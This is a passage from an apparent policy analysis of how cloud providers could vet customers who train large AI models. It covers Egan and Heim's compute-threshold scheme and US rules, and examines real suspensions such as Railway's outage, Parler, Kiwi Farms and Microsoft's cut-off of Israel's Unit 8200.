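Customers do not always know in advance how much compute they will need, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The customer in the earlier example performs 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. If the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the customer would reach the first warning after about 145 days, the second after 231 and the threshold after 289. The provider would have about eight weeks after the second warning to finish its checks, or it would have to end the customer's access.

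Egan and Heim expected providers to be surprised by few customers, because chips were scarce and anyone who wanted thousands of them had to negotiate with sales staff, who would learn something about the customer in the process. They also expected most customers to use either far less or far more compute than the threshold.

### Why banks check their customers

The scheme draws on banking rules. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and later laws, American banks must identify their customers and the beneficial owners behind them, assess each customer's risk, look more closely at the riskier ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, enforces these duties.

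Few banks met the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Egan and Heim recount that reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. That is a small sum for a bank, so the penalty probably worked mainly by convincing other banks that the regulator would now enforce the requirements. Customers in the model similarly respond to what they believe a provider will do.

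Deterring a cloud provider might take a larger penalty. In an earlier example, a provider would have lost about $45 million by ending a contract, so it tolerated a breach that did it $10 million of harm. A fine for tolerating the breach would have to exceed $35 million to change that decision. If the regulator discovered only half of such cases, the fine would have to exceed $70 million.

A duty to report would require less of the provider than a duty to terminate. A bank that reports a suspicious payment passes the matter to the government and does not have to decide alone whether to give up the customer. A cloud provider with the same duty could report a large customer and keep earning revenue from it until the government told the provider to stop serving the customer. The provider would still risk offending the customer, but it could say that the law required the report, and its competitors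 would have the same duty.

Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers divided their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try something similar with compute. They recommend that regulators investigate some companies themselves and pay employees who report violations, as US law now does for money laundering.

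### Privacy, cost and gaps in coverage

Egan and Heim respond to the objection that customer checks invade privacy by saying that a provider would count chip-hours, which it already does for billing, and would not need to read any code or data. This is a good answer about usage but an incomplete one about identity, because under their scheme providers would also collect owners' home addresses and ask whether directors have ties to a "country of concern". An honest engineer who once worked at a Chinese university could find this intrusive and might lose business because of it.

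Customers outside the United States also object that the provider would report them to a foreign government. European courts have struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report customers in US-allied countries to those customers' own governments, which could then exchange some of the information with the US government. This would take longer to arrange than a domestic rule and would not help customers in countries without such an agreement.

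The cost could also be large. Financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme would affect only a small number of customers, at a few providers with ample resources. A company that spends $50 million on a training run can afford to comply. But in 2023 they expected the compute used in training to keep doubling every six to 12 months, so a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year. Raising the threshold would keep the cost down but exclude models that would once have counted as dangerous.

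The scheme would also miss companies that own their chips, unless the government extends it to them, and customers who go to a provider in another country. Egan and Heim acknowledge both limits. They hope that other governments will adopt similar rules, and they suggest that the United States could withhold chips from those that do not.

Within one country, a customer could still divide its work among several providers. Providers could compare their customer lists using private set intersection, a technique that shows two companies the names on both lists without revealing the rest. Competition law might be an obstacle, but the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing of information on cyber threats is unlikely to violate it. Egan and Heim wanted the agencies to publish similar guidance for compute. Name-matching would fail if a customer used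 a different company for each contract, so it depends on providers also checking who the beneficial owners are.

A newer objection is that the scheme concentrates on training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that developers can now get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A capability that would otherwise need 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training might then need only 10<sup>24</sup>. Providers could in principle check the customers who run such models, but these customers send huge numbers of small requests, often automatically. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on privacy more than counting the chips in a training run does.

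Some providers may not want to find violations. Heim and colleagues observe that a provider with close financial ties to an AI developer has an unusually strong reason to help it file false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. Better measurements and more forms would not solve this problem. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection, and in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

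### What US law requires

American administrations have been trying to require cloud providers to check their customers since 2021, when an executive order directed the Commerce Department to make providers verify who was opening accounts. The order was meant to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. The October 2023 order on AI directed the department to propose also requiring providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

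In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify all their foreign customers, including those using very little compute, and to report large training runs by foreigners. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised the idea of checking every foreign customer. It doubted that the checks would stop cyberattacks and worried about privacy and the competitiveness of American clouds.

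The 2023 order only told the department to propose identity checks on providers, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that the order imposed them. A proposed rule is not binding until the department adopts it, and the government revoked the order in January 2025.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company that rents the same chips in another country does not import them. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, export rules did not directly regulate access through the cloud as of July 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate this access where national security or foreign policy is at risk. Members introduced the bill in the House in April 2025 and in the Senate that December, and it was still before Congress in July 2026.

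The Commerce Department already has some indirect controls over cloud access. It can restrict access as a condition of a licence to export chips, and in May 2025 it issued guidance on training AI models for others. An American company may need a licence to train a model if it knows that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Applying the guidance therefore depends on what the provider knows about its customer and the customer's purpose, but the provider's data are least informative about purpose.

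Sanctions law also applies, as it did to Funnull. It takes effect once the government names somebody, so the provider has to recognise a customer's name or owner but does not have to judge what the customer is computing.

### Restricted customers and resellers

A chip seller loses control of a chip once it has exported it, while a cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and shut off access at any time. Heim and Egan (2023) made this point in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment they sent to the Commerce Department.

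They used this to argue against banning all Chinese customers from American clouds. A ban could drive those customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own industry. They preferred to deny very large amounts of compute only to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. They also wanted providers to report every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in smaller jobs from one country might reveal that developers were splitting up their work, and the government could then tighten the rules quickly.

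The difficulty of tracking exported chips supports their comparison. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the group showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers it had already shipped. A cloud provider knows where its own machines are, but it also needs to know who is using them, and a blacklisted company that rents through a shell company looks like an ordinary paying customer.

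*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends stricter checks for risky chip buyers, some of which would also suit cloud providers. Specialised software can search corporate filings for links between a buyer and companies on the government's lists, though it will miss links that aren't in its data. A provider or an auditor can also check whether a customer's stated use fits its line of business. For example, they should ask why a small biology laboratory is renting an enormous cluster. The paper rates the stricter identity checks as moderately effective. It rates the comparison with a customer's business as weak because a front company can choose a line of business that explains heavy use. Its two authors based these ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods.

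Resellers make it harder for a provider to learn who is using its chips. A reseller gets one bill for the combined use of all its customers, so a restricted company's training run may look like the ordinary business of fifty small firms. Cluster-level data could still show that thousands of the reseller's chips were working on one job, which would be unusual for small firms. The provider would then have to ask the reseller who was running it.

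A provider may prefer not to ask a large reseller about its customers. Commerce Department guidance tells exporters that they must investigate warning signs and may not "self-blind", for instance by having sales staff discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. A provider that never asks behaves in much the same way, even if it is not exporting anything. It could require every reseller to name any customer above a certain size, but the requirement would have little effect unless the provider was willing to lose a reseller that refused.

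## Suspensions and terminations of ordinary customers

Most cloud customers are small relative to their provider, which would lose little revenue by cutting off one that pays $500 a month. So in the earlier model, the chance that the provider acts on a breach it has detected (*a*) should be close to 1 for such customers. This is hard to check because providers publish little about whom they cut off, and most of the evidence comes from customers who complained.

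### Published figures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires many hosting companies to report every year on how they moderate content. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers 2025, and smaller hosts also publish reports, such as Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026). The requirement applies to content in the EU, so a provider doesn't have to report how many American customers it suspended for mining cryptocurrency.

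Akamai, which rents out servers and speeds up the delivery of other companies' websites, lists the abuse cases it handled in the first half of 2025 (Akamai, 2026).

| Type of abuse | Cases |
|---|---|
| Insecure service that others could exploit | 3,381 |
| Copyright infringement | 2,945 |
| Malicious activity | 2,932 |
| Phishing | 1,475 |
| Spam | 1,115 |
| Login attacks | 993 |
| Trademark infringement | 353 |
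| Malware | 352 |
| Botnets | 336 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 36 |
| Other | 55 |

These add up to 13,973 cases, or about 77 a day. Nearly a quarter involve insecure services, where the customer has probably been careless rather than malicious.

Akamai does not look for violations itself. A tool sorts the complaints that arrive by email and forwards most of them to the customer concerned, who can remove the material or contest the complaint. Akamai may automatically restrict the network access of customers who don't reply in time. It restricts child sexual abuse material as soon as it learns of it, but it took five days on average to act on a notice.

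Akamai does not say how many customers it suspended. There also appears to be no public worldwide data on how many accounts AWS, Microsoft or Google Cloud suspend, why, and how many they later restore. Without this data, nobody outside the companies can estimate *a*, even for the customers whose revenue matters least.

### The Railway outage

Railway hosts other developers' software so that they don't have to manage servers. It has more than three million users. According to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* (2026), Railway says it spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud, which is a lot for most companies but well under a thousandth of Google Cloud's revenue.

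Railway's relationship with Google was already poor. In 2023 Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, complained that Google had automatically lowered Railway's capacity limit and then refused to raise it. By March 2025 Railway had moved its customers' software onto its own machines, but it left its main database and control systems on Google Cloud because it considered the risk acceptable. In early 2026 demand outgrew its own machines, and it began renting extra capacity from AWS and Google.

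On 19 May 2026 an automated Google system suspended many accounts at once, including Railway's. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe what followed from inside Railway. Monitoring software raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC. By 22:19 staff had worked out that Google had suspended the company's production account, and three minutes later they filed an urgent ticket and contacted their account manager at Google. Google restored access at 22:29. (The report gives 22:20 as the time of the suspension, but staff had identified it a minute before that, so it probably lasted closer to twenty minutes than nine.)

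Restoring the account did not restart what had been running on it. The first storage disk came back after 40 minutes, the last after 85, and the network after about three hours. By then the failure had spread to machines that Google did not own, because Railway's network relies on a directory of where each customer's software is running. The directory was on Google Cloud, and the rest of the network held only temporary copies. Once these began to expire at 22:35, visitors could no longer reach software still running on AWS or on Railway's own machines. The outage lasted about eight hours, until 06:14. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) notes that Railway's customers could not even retrieve their backups during the outage.

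Accounts differ on whether Google gave any warning. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google suspended Railway "incorrectly" and did not contact individual customers beforehand. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports, without naming its source, that Google Cloud had noticed a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had already warned the affected users that it might lock them out. Both accounts could be true if Railway was not among the users Google warned, or if the warning went to an address that nobody at Railway was checking.

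Sharwood (2026) reports in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* that Angelo Saraceno, an engineer at Railway, suggested the company had somehow triggered an enforcement rule. This is plausible, since a company that runs code for three million users probably has some cryptocurrency miners among them, and Google's system might have attributed those users' activity to Railway. But this is still a guess, because Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ reported on it.

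Saraceno also said Google's support team took an hour to engage. According to Railway's own timeline, Google restored access seven minutes after the ticket, so he may have meant help with the disks and network. Railway took full responsibility for a design that let one provider's action bring down its whole platform, but not for the suspension.

Google's quick reversal fits a mistake better than a real breach, since nothing in Railway's report suggests that Google asked Railway to fix anything first. But the public evidence can't rule out that Google found some mining and reversed its decision because it did not want to lose $24 million a year.

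The case weakens the argument that cloud contracts can set a low threshold for suspension because the provider can easily undo it. Railway was without its account for some twenty minutes but lost about eight hours of service. It then announced that it would keep Google Cloud only as a backup and spread its databases across AWS and its own machines. If Google ever has a good reason to threaten Railway with suspension, the threat will be less effective.

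After Google shut off the operator of wind and solar plants in 2018, it promised to stop automatically suspending established customers for suspected fraud if they paid offline, for example by invoice, 9to5Google reported at the time. It also said it would delay suspending established customers who paid online. Railway was an established customer by 2026, but the promise concerned fraud, so it may not have covered a sweep against other kinds of abuse.

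### Mistakes and appeals

Smaller customers can wait much longer for a correction. SSLMate, which manages security certificates for websites, lost access to Google Cloud once in 2024 and again on two consecutive Fridays in autumn 2025. It had based its system on a suggestion in Google's documentation.

*Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (agwa.name, 2025) describes how the appeal of the first of these suspensions went wrong. Google's support staff wanted the owner to write from the email address on the account, but Google had disabled that address, so messages from it bounced. They also asked for project numbers that he could see only by logging in. After he verified a phone number, Google let him back in, then locked him out again the next day. He regained full access about 19 hours later, and Google never told him why it had suspended him.

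Google says it usually answers an appeal over a suspended project within two business days. That may be quick enough for a hobby website, but an online shop could lose a weekend's sales. Railway had an account manager to call, so it lost access for minutes instead of days when it was suspended by mistake. Customers with the least influence over a provider may therefore wait longest for it to correct an error.

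Publicity can also help customers regain access. In November 2026 Google disabled the account of a developer named Noah while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Millions of people saw his post about it, a Google DeepMind employee promised a fix, and Google restored the account within a day. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed a system that looks for hijacked accounts. This was a personal account, not a Google Cloud one, but it is a rare case in which Google publicly admitted a false positive.

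Google also said that it normally warns a user who misuses Antigravity or its Gemini models, and then disables only the misused service. It promised to let more people recover their accounts by text message. Sharma points out that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

Customers can lose cloud accounts through a provider's mistake rather than enforcement. In 2024 Google deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google staff had left a setting blank. The Stack mentions this deletion alongside the Railway outage, but it has no bearing on how Google treats customers who break its rules.

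### Cut-offs over content and sanctions

WikiLeaks moved its website to AWS in late November 2010, while it was publishing American diplomatic cables and somebody was flooding its servers with traffic. AWS stopped hosting the site on 1 December, a day after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon about it. Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision. It said that AWS's terms required customers to control the rights to their content, that WikiLeaks did not control the rights to the documents, and that WikiLeaks could not have removed the names of everybody the cables might endanger.

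Amazon's first reason was weak, since American copyright law does not protect works of the federal government. The second was more serious, but no court had tested it or ordered Amazon to act. Outsiders still cannot tell whether Amazon would have enforced its terms without the senator's interest. WikiLeaks returned to a Swedish host almost at once. When another company stopped directing visitors to WikiLeaks' main web address, supporters put up more than a thousand copies of the site within days.

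Parler, a social network popular with the American right, had more trouble finding a new host. AWS suspended it on 10 January 2021, four days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol. AWS said that over the preceding weeks it had alerted Parler to 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler could not remove such posts fast enough. So AWS had known about the violations for weeks and kept the service running. The attack probably changed AWS's decision by raising *H*, the harm a provider expects from tolerating a breach.

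Parler sued and asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore its service, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach before AWS could terminate. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. She pointed out that the next clause let AWS terminate immediately, without waiting 30 days, whenever it had the right to suspend, and that a breach gave it that right. Parler had not denied that it was in breach.

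Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter, a larger AWS customer, to remove a competitor. The judge found very little evidence of this. She accepted that Parler might suffer lasting harm, but rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content. Her ruling decided only whether Parler should get its service back while the case continued. Parler later dropped the federal suit and brought another in a state court.

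Parler said that several other large hosts had turned it down, and it stayed offline for about five weeks before a small company agreed to host it. A competitor would normally want an evicted customer's revenue, but every host could see from the news the risks of hosting Parler. Publicity can therefore have some of the effect of a boycott without any agreement between providers, though only for customers notorious enough to make the news.

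In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft responded within days by cutting off Nayara's staff email and Teams messaging. Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off. It petitioned the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service a few days later, before the court ruled on the merits.

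The sequence suggests that the lawsuit helped, but Microsoft could also have changed its mind after its lawyers looked more closely at the sanctions. Nayara was renting office software, not computing power, and was not accused of misusing it, so the case is poor evidence on whether providers punish misconduct. It is more informative about foreign customers. A provider may apply one government's rules to them in a country where those rules don't hold, but a local court may give them some leverage.

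### What happened to Kiwi Farms

These cases do not show whether withdrawing a service stops the conduct the provider objects to. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examines this question for Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment of individuals. News reports have linked the harassment to at least three suicides. In September 2022, after a campaign by one of the forum's targets, the security company Cloudflare stopped protecting the site from attacks that flood it with traffic. Several other companies dropped the site over the following months.

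The three researchers compared activity before and after, using the forum's own posts, messages from the Telegram channel to which some members moved, and estimates of web traffic. The forum was offline on and off for several weeks. Traffic shifted to web addresses the forum had abandoned, then back to its main address once the campaigners lost interest, and users returned quickly.

But they did not all return. Posts, threads, active users and traffic all settled at about half their earlier level. Roughly 87% of casual users left, while half of the core members stayed. The publicity also attracted newcomers, whose posts became more toxic during their first weeks on the forum.

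The campaigners failed in their aim of shutting the forum down, despite the efforts of several companies. Halving its activity could still spare some people a good deal of misery if harassment falls along with the number of posts, but that is doubtful when the most committed members are the most likely to stay. Vu and colleagues conclude that withdrawing services, even by court order, is unlikely to work well unless the authorities can also stop the people who run the site.

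The study follows one forum and does not compare it with a similar one that kept its services, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. It also measures how withdrawal affected a customer that refused to change, but not how the threat of withdrawal affects others. If another forum tightened its rules after seeing what happened to Kiwi Farms, the study would not have detected it.

A forum is also easy to move, because it needs only a few servers and protection against attacks, and many companies sell both. A customer that depends on thousands of linked chips could not come back online elsewhere within days. The results therefore apply best to phishing sites, scam shops and other small operations.

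### The dispute over neutrality

Days before Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, it argued against dropping such customers. In a statement on 31 August 2022, it compared itself to a telephone company, which does not cut off a subscriber for saying vile things. It said that after it dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017, and again after it dropped the forum 8chan in 2019, authoritarian governments asked it more often to stop protecting human rights organisations, sometimes quoting Cloudflare's own reasons for the terminations.

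Cloudflare thought that a company could reasonably decline to host material, but that nobody should lose protection against attacks because of their opinions. It still blocked Kiwi Farms on 3 September, a decision it called dangerous, saying that threats on the forum had created an immediate danger to human life and that the police could not respond quickly enough.

*The Internet Is Not Facebook* (2022), by the American digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, makes a broader case for neutrality. It argues that a social network can delete one post, but a company deeper in the internet's infrastructure often has to cut off a whole site or do nothing. Customers seldom get a chance to contest the decision, and unpopular groups are likely to suffer when infrastructure companies respond to public pressure. The Railway outage had nothing to do with opinions, but it was similarly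 indiscriminate. If some of Railway's users were mining cryptocurrency, Google stopped them by disconnecting everyone else on the platform as well.

Those who want infrastructure companies to take responsibility reply that continuing a service is also a choice. They argue that protecting a forum helps it survive, and that the people its members harass may leave the internet and so lose their own freedom of speech. A court can take months to act, while a member can post a victim's home address in a minute. Providers also routinely judge how customers use their services. AWS bans cryptocurrency mining, which is legal in most countries, so it would be odd if the company were free to act against miners but not against people who incite violence.

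Much of the disagreement is about whether another institution could act in time. If a court can rule within a day, a provider loses little by leaving the decision to it. If not, staying neutral means letting the harm continue. The argument for neutrality is also much stronger for lawful speech than for attacks on other people's computers. A provider can often confirm an attack from network records without evaluating anyone's opinions, and hardly anyone thinks it should wait for a court ruling before stopping one.

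The effect of a refusal also depends on how easily the customer can replace the service. A website that loses its host can usually find another, so one host's refusal doesn't silence it. But if only a few companies sell a service the customer needs, refusal by all of them is close to a ban. Large providers therefore have reason to publish clear rules and hear appeals, even if they need not serve everyone.

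### Which cases become public

The cases in this section are not a representative sample of suspensions. Railway became news because three million users lost a service, and Parler because it was already famous. When a florist deletes a phishing page from her hacked website after a notice from her provider, neither she nor the provider has a reason to publicise it.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a provider sends 10,000 abuse notices in a year. Customers fix the problem in 9,800 cases, and the provider suspends the customers in the other 200, ten of them by mistake. If half of the wrongly suspended customers complain publicly, and only one in a hundred of the rest attracts attention, the public hears of about seven suspensions, five of which were mistakes. A newspaper reader could reasonably conclude that most suspensions are errors, when the true share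 is 5%. The reader would also hear nothing about the 9,800 resolved cases or the customers who never broke the rules because they feared losing their accounts.

The label "mistake" is also uncertain, because customers who broke the rules have good reason to deny it and providers rarely reply in detail, partly to protect the customer's privacy and partly to avoid teaching others how to escape detection. Akamai's count of 13,973 cases comes closer to a record of routine enforcement than news stories do, but it would be much more useful if Akamai also published how many customers fixed the problem, how many it cut off, and how many of those it later let back in.

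## Cases in which the customer is a state

A provider's terms can be harder to enforce against a government than against a company. A government can keep its work secret by law, and it may be able to make a provider change the terms before signing. In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's service under its standard terms, but Google and Amazon had reportedly given up the right to do so in their contracts with Israel.

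### How Unit 8200 came to use Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, comparable to the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft executives near Seattle to discuss moving intelligence data to Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* recounts what followed, based on a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The Guardian published its report on 6 August 2025.

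According to these sources, the unit's own servers had room for the phone calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Sariel wanted to store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By early 2022 Microsoft's engineers were working with the unit daily on a separate area of Azure designed for it. By July 2025 the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes of data in Microsoft's Dutch data centres, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence officers said the recordings had helped the army plan air strikes in Gaza and had prevented attacks on Israelis.

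Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. It said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. After publication, the army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later findings.

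The unit's leaders hoped to store ten times as much data, and in 2023 Microsoft expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from the unit over five years. That is a small sum for Microsoft, but internal documents also described the partnership as a "powerful brand moment" for Azure.

### Two reviews with different results

Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products once. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that this use had soared after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that the military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance. Microsoft did its own review and hired an outside firm, and together they interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Defence Ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. It added that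 it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in clouds that other companies ran.

The Guardian's report led to a second review. On 15 August Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and nobody opened the ministry's files.

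On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions. It did so while the review was still under way, before it had a complete account of what the unit had done.

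Both reviews relied on employees and documents inside Microsoft, but only the second found a problem, most likely because the Guardian had told Microsoft where to look. Smith thanked the newspaper and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

Privacy probably explains only part of the failure. The Guardian had also obtained Microsoft's internal documents, and an intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of server space for audio files. If the source is right, someone at Microsoft could have asked questions in 2022 without opening any recordings.

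### Why Microsoft acted

Smith said Microsoft had acted on two principles. It does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it protects its customers' privacy, which is why it did not read the ministry's data. He also emphasised that Microsoft was a company and not a government, so it could decide what to sell and to whom. This reasoning let Microsoft withdraw a service without judging whether Israel's intelligence work was legal.

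Microsoft was also under pressure from employees, investors and protesters. A Microsoft engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025. In July, 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it dealt with customers who misused its AI tools, though their shares were worth only $80 million. In August, protesters camped at the company's headquarters and entered Smith's office, and Microsoft then fired two employees.

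The effects of the protests and the press are difficult to separate. The protests began well before the Guardian's report, and in May Microsoft responded to them by clearing the ministry. It changed its position only after journalists published specific allegations that it could check. Without pressure from its employees, though, Microsoft might not have acted on the report. In terms of the earlier model, the journalists raised the chance of detection, and the protests raised the harm Microsoft would suffer by tolerating a breach.

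The location of the data may have added to the pressure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft was thought to fear legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, where some of the servers were. Unit 8200 had continued with the project despite a 2022 warning from Israel's Justice Ministry that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law.

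### What the unit lost

The suspension came seven weeks after the Guardian's report. The unit moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes of data, out of the Netherlands within days of the report, according to the Guardian's account as relayed by JTA, a Jewish news agency. Military officials said that the unit had backed up its data and lost nothing, Fabian reports in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

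Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to AWS. Neither the army nor Amazon answered the newspaper's questions about this, and Microsoft cited only press reports when it later mentioned the plan. The claims that the recordings left the Netherlands and that Amazon was to receive them therefore both come from the Guardian's reporting. Only the plan to use AWS has been described, not the data's arrival there.

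Storage is the easiest part of a cloud service to replace. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) explains that the unit also used Azure to process incoming data and search it for patterns, and that rebuilding this on another cloud would take time and technical work. An Israeli security official nevertheless told the Associated Press that the block had not damaged the army's operational capabilities, but Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* warned that it could harm national security because the recordings helped the army discover planned attacks. An official has reason to play down such a loss in public, but a small loss is plausible because the unit had advance warning of the block.

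The sanction was also narrow. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with software, cloud services and AI translation, and to do cybersecurity work for Israel. *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, notes that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the same work to one of those.

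Microsoft may have ended its own part in the surveillance, but no public evidence suggests that the surveillance itself stopped. Ending its involvement can satisfy a provider that mainly wants to protect its reputation, but whether the surveillance stopped matters more to anyone who hopes that cloud companies can restrain a government.

### Critics and consequences

Hossam Nasr, a dismissed employee and an organiser of the No Azure for Apartheid campaign, called the decision an unprecedented win but objected that Microsoft had disabled only a few services for one unit. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) welcomed it as a first step and asked Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities. In May 2026 the EFF joined Amnesty International and three other groups in a letter asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend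 any business tied to serious abuses.

That month, the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left the company, as did several managers from what Globes calls the "governance" department. Globes reported that investigators from headquarters had questioned Haimovich about whether the subsidiary had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and that they had also examined military units other than Unit 8200. Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge of the Israeli office.

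The investigators paid particular attention to the sales department that dealt with the ministry. Macaulay found that sales staff are often reluctant to enforce contracts. The problem may have been worse at Microsoft Israel, because some of the engineers who worked with Unit 8200 had once served in it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports, citing the Guardian, that Microsoft also examined whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties.

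Microsoft closed the case later in 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It also discloses that the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft promised five improvements:

- stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts
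- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries
- regular reviews of its policies as circumstances change, especially in conflict zones
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- a new channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

Most of these would help Microsoft learn about a breach from its own staff, which is sensible given how it learned about this one. But the investigators never established what the recordings contained or how the army used them. The Decoder criticises this gap and points out that Microsoft did not mention the departures from its Israeli office.

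Enforcing the terms probably cost Microsoft more than the revenue from the disabled subscriptions. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, citing Globes, reports that the ministry was expected to seek smaller renewals of its main Microsoft contracts in 2026, and that Israel had already moved some defence systems to Amazon and Google. A provider estimating the cost of a partial suspension therefore has to consider all its business with the customer. In August Microsoft appointed a new head of its Israeli office, Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's for a decade. The same month, KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that the encampment's organisers were still asking Microsoft to stop supplying the Israeli military.

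### The argument against depending on a foreign provider

Some Israelis concluded instead that a foreign company should not be able to switch off part of a country's defences. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argues that intelligence was only the first area at risk. Armies also run maps, logistics and communications on commercial clouds, and civilians rely on them for airport security and air-raid alerts. If a provider decided during a war that some of these uses were misuse, it could cut soldiers off from systems they needed that day. Keeping the servers inside Israel would not prevent this if the provider could still disable them from abroad.

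Even people who approve of what Microsoft did can reasonably share this worry. Israelis did not elect the compliance department of a foreign company, and that department could make a mistake, as Google did with much smaller customers. Supporters of the suspension can reply that Palestinians had no vote on the surveillance either, and that no company has to sell its services for a purpose it objects to.

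The institute proposed that Israel build its own systems or demand "ironclad contractual guarantees" from its providers. It assumed that Israel's largest government cloud contract lacked such guarantees. A month after the suspension, journalists reported that the contract had contained them since 2021.

### The Nimbus contract

Israel signed a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus with Google and Amazon in 2021. It runs for at least seven years and supplies cloud and AI services to government agencies, security services and the military. Microsoft went to court after losing its bid for the contract, but later withdrew its appeal.

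In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian described the terms of Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, using leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry that included a final version of the contract. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, +972's article as republished by The Wire, reports that the contract bars the companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or they later change their policies. If they did, they would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to a ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

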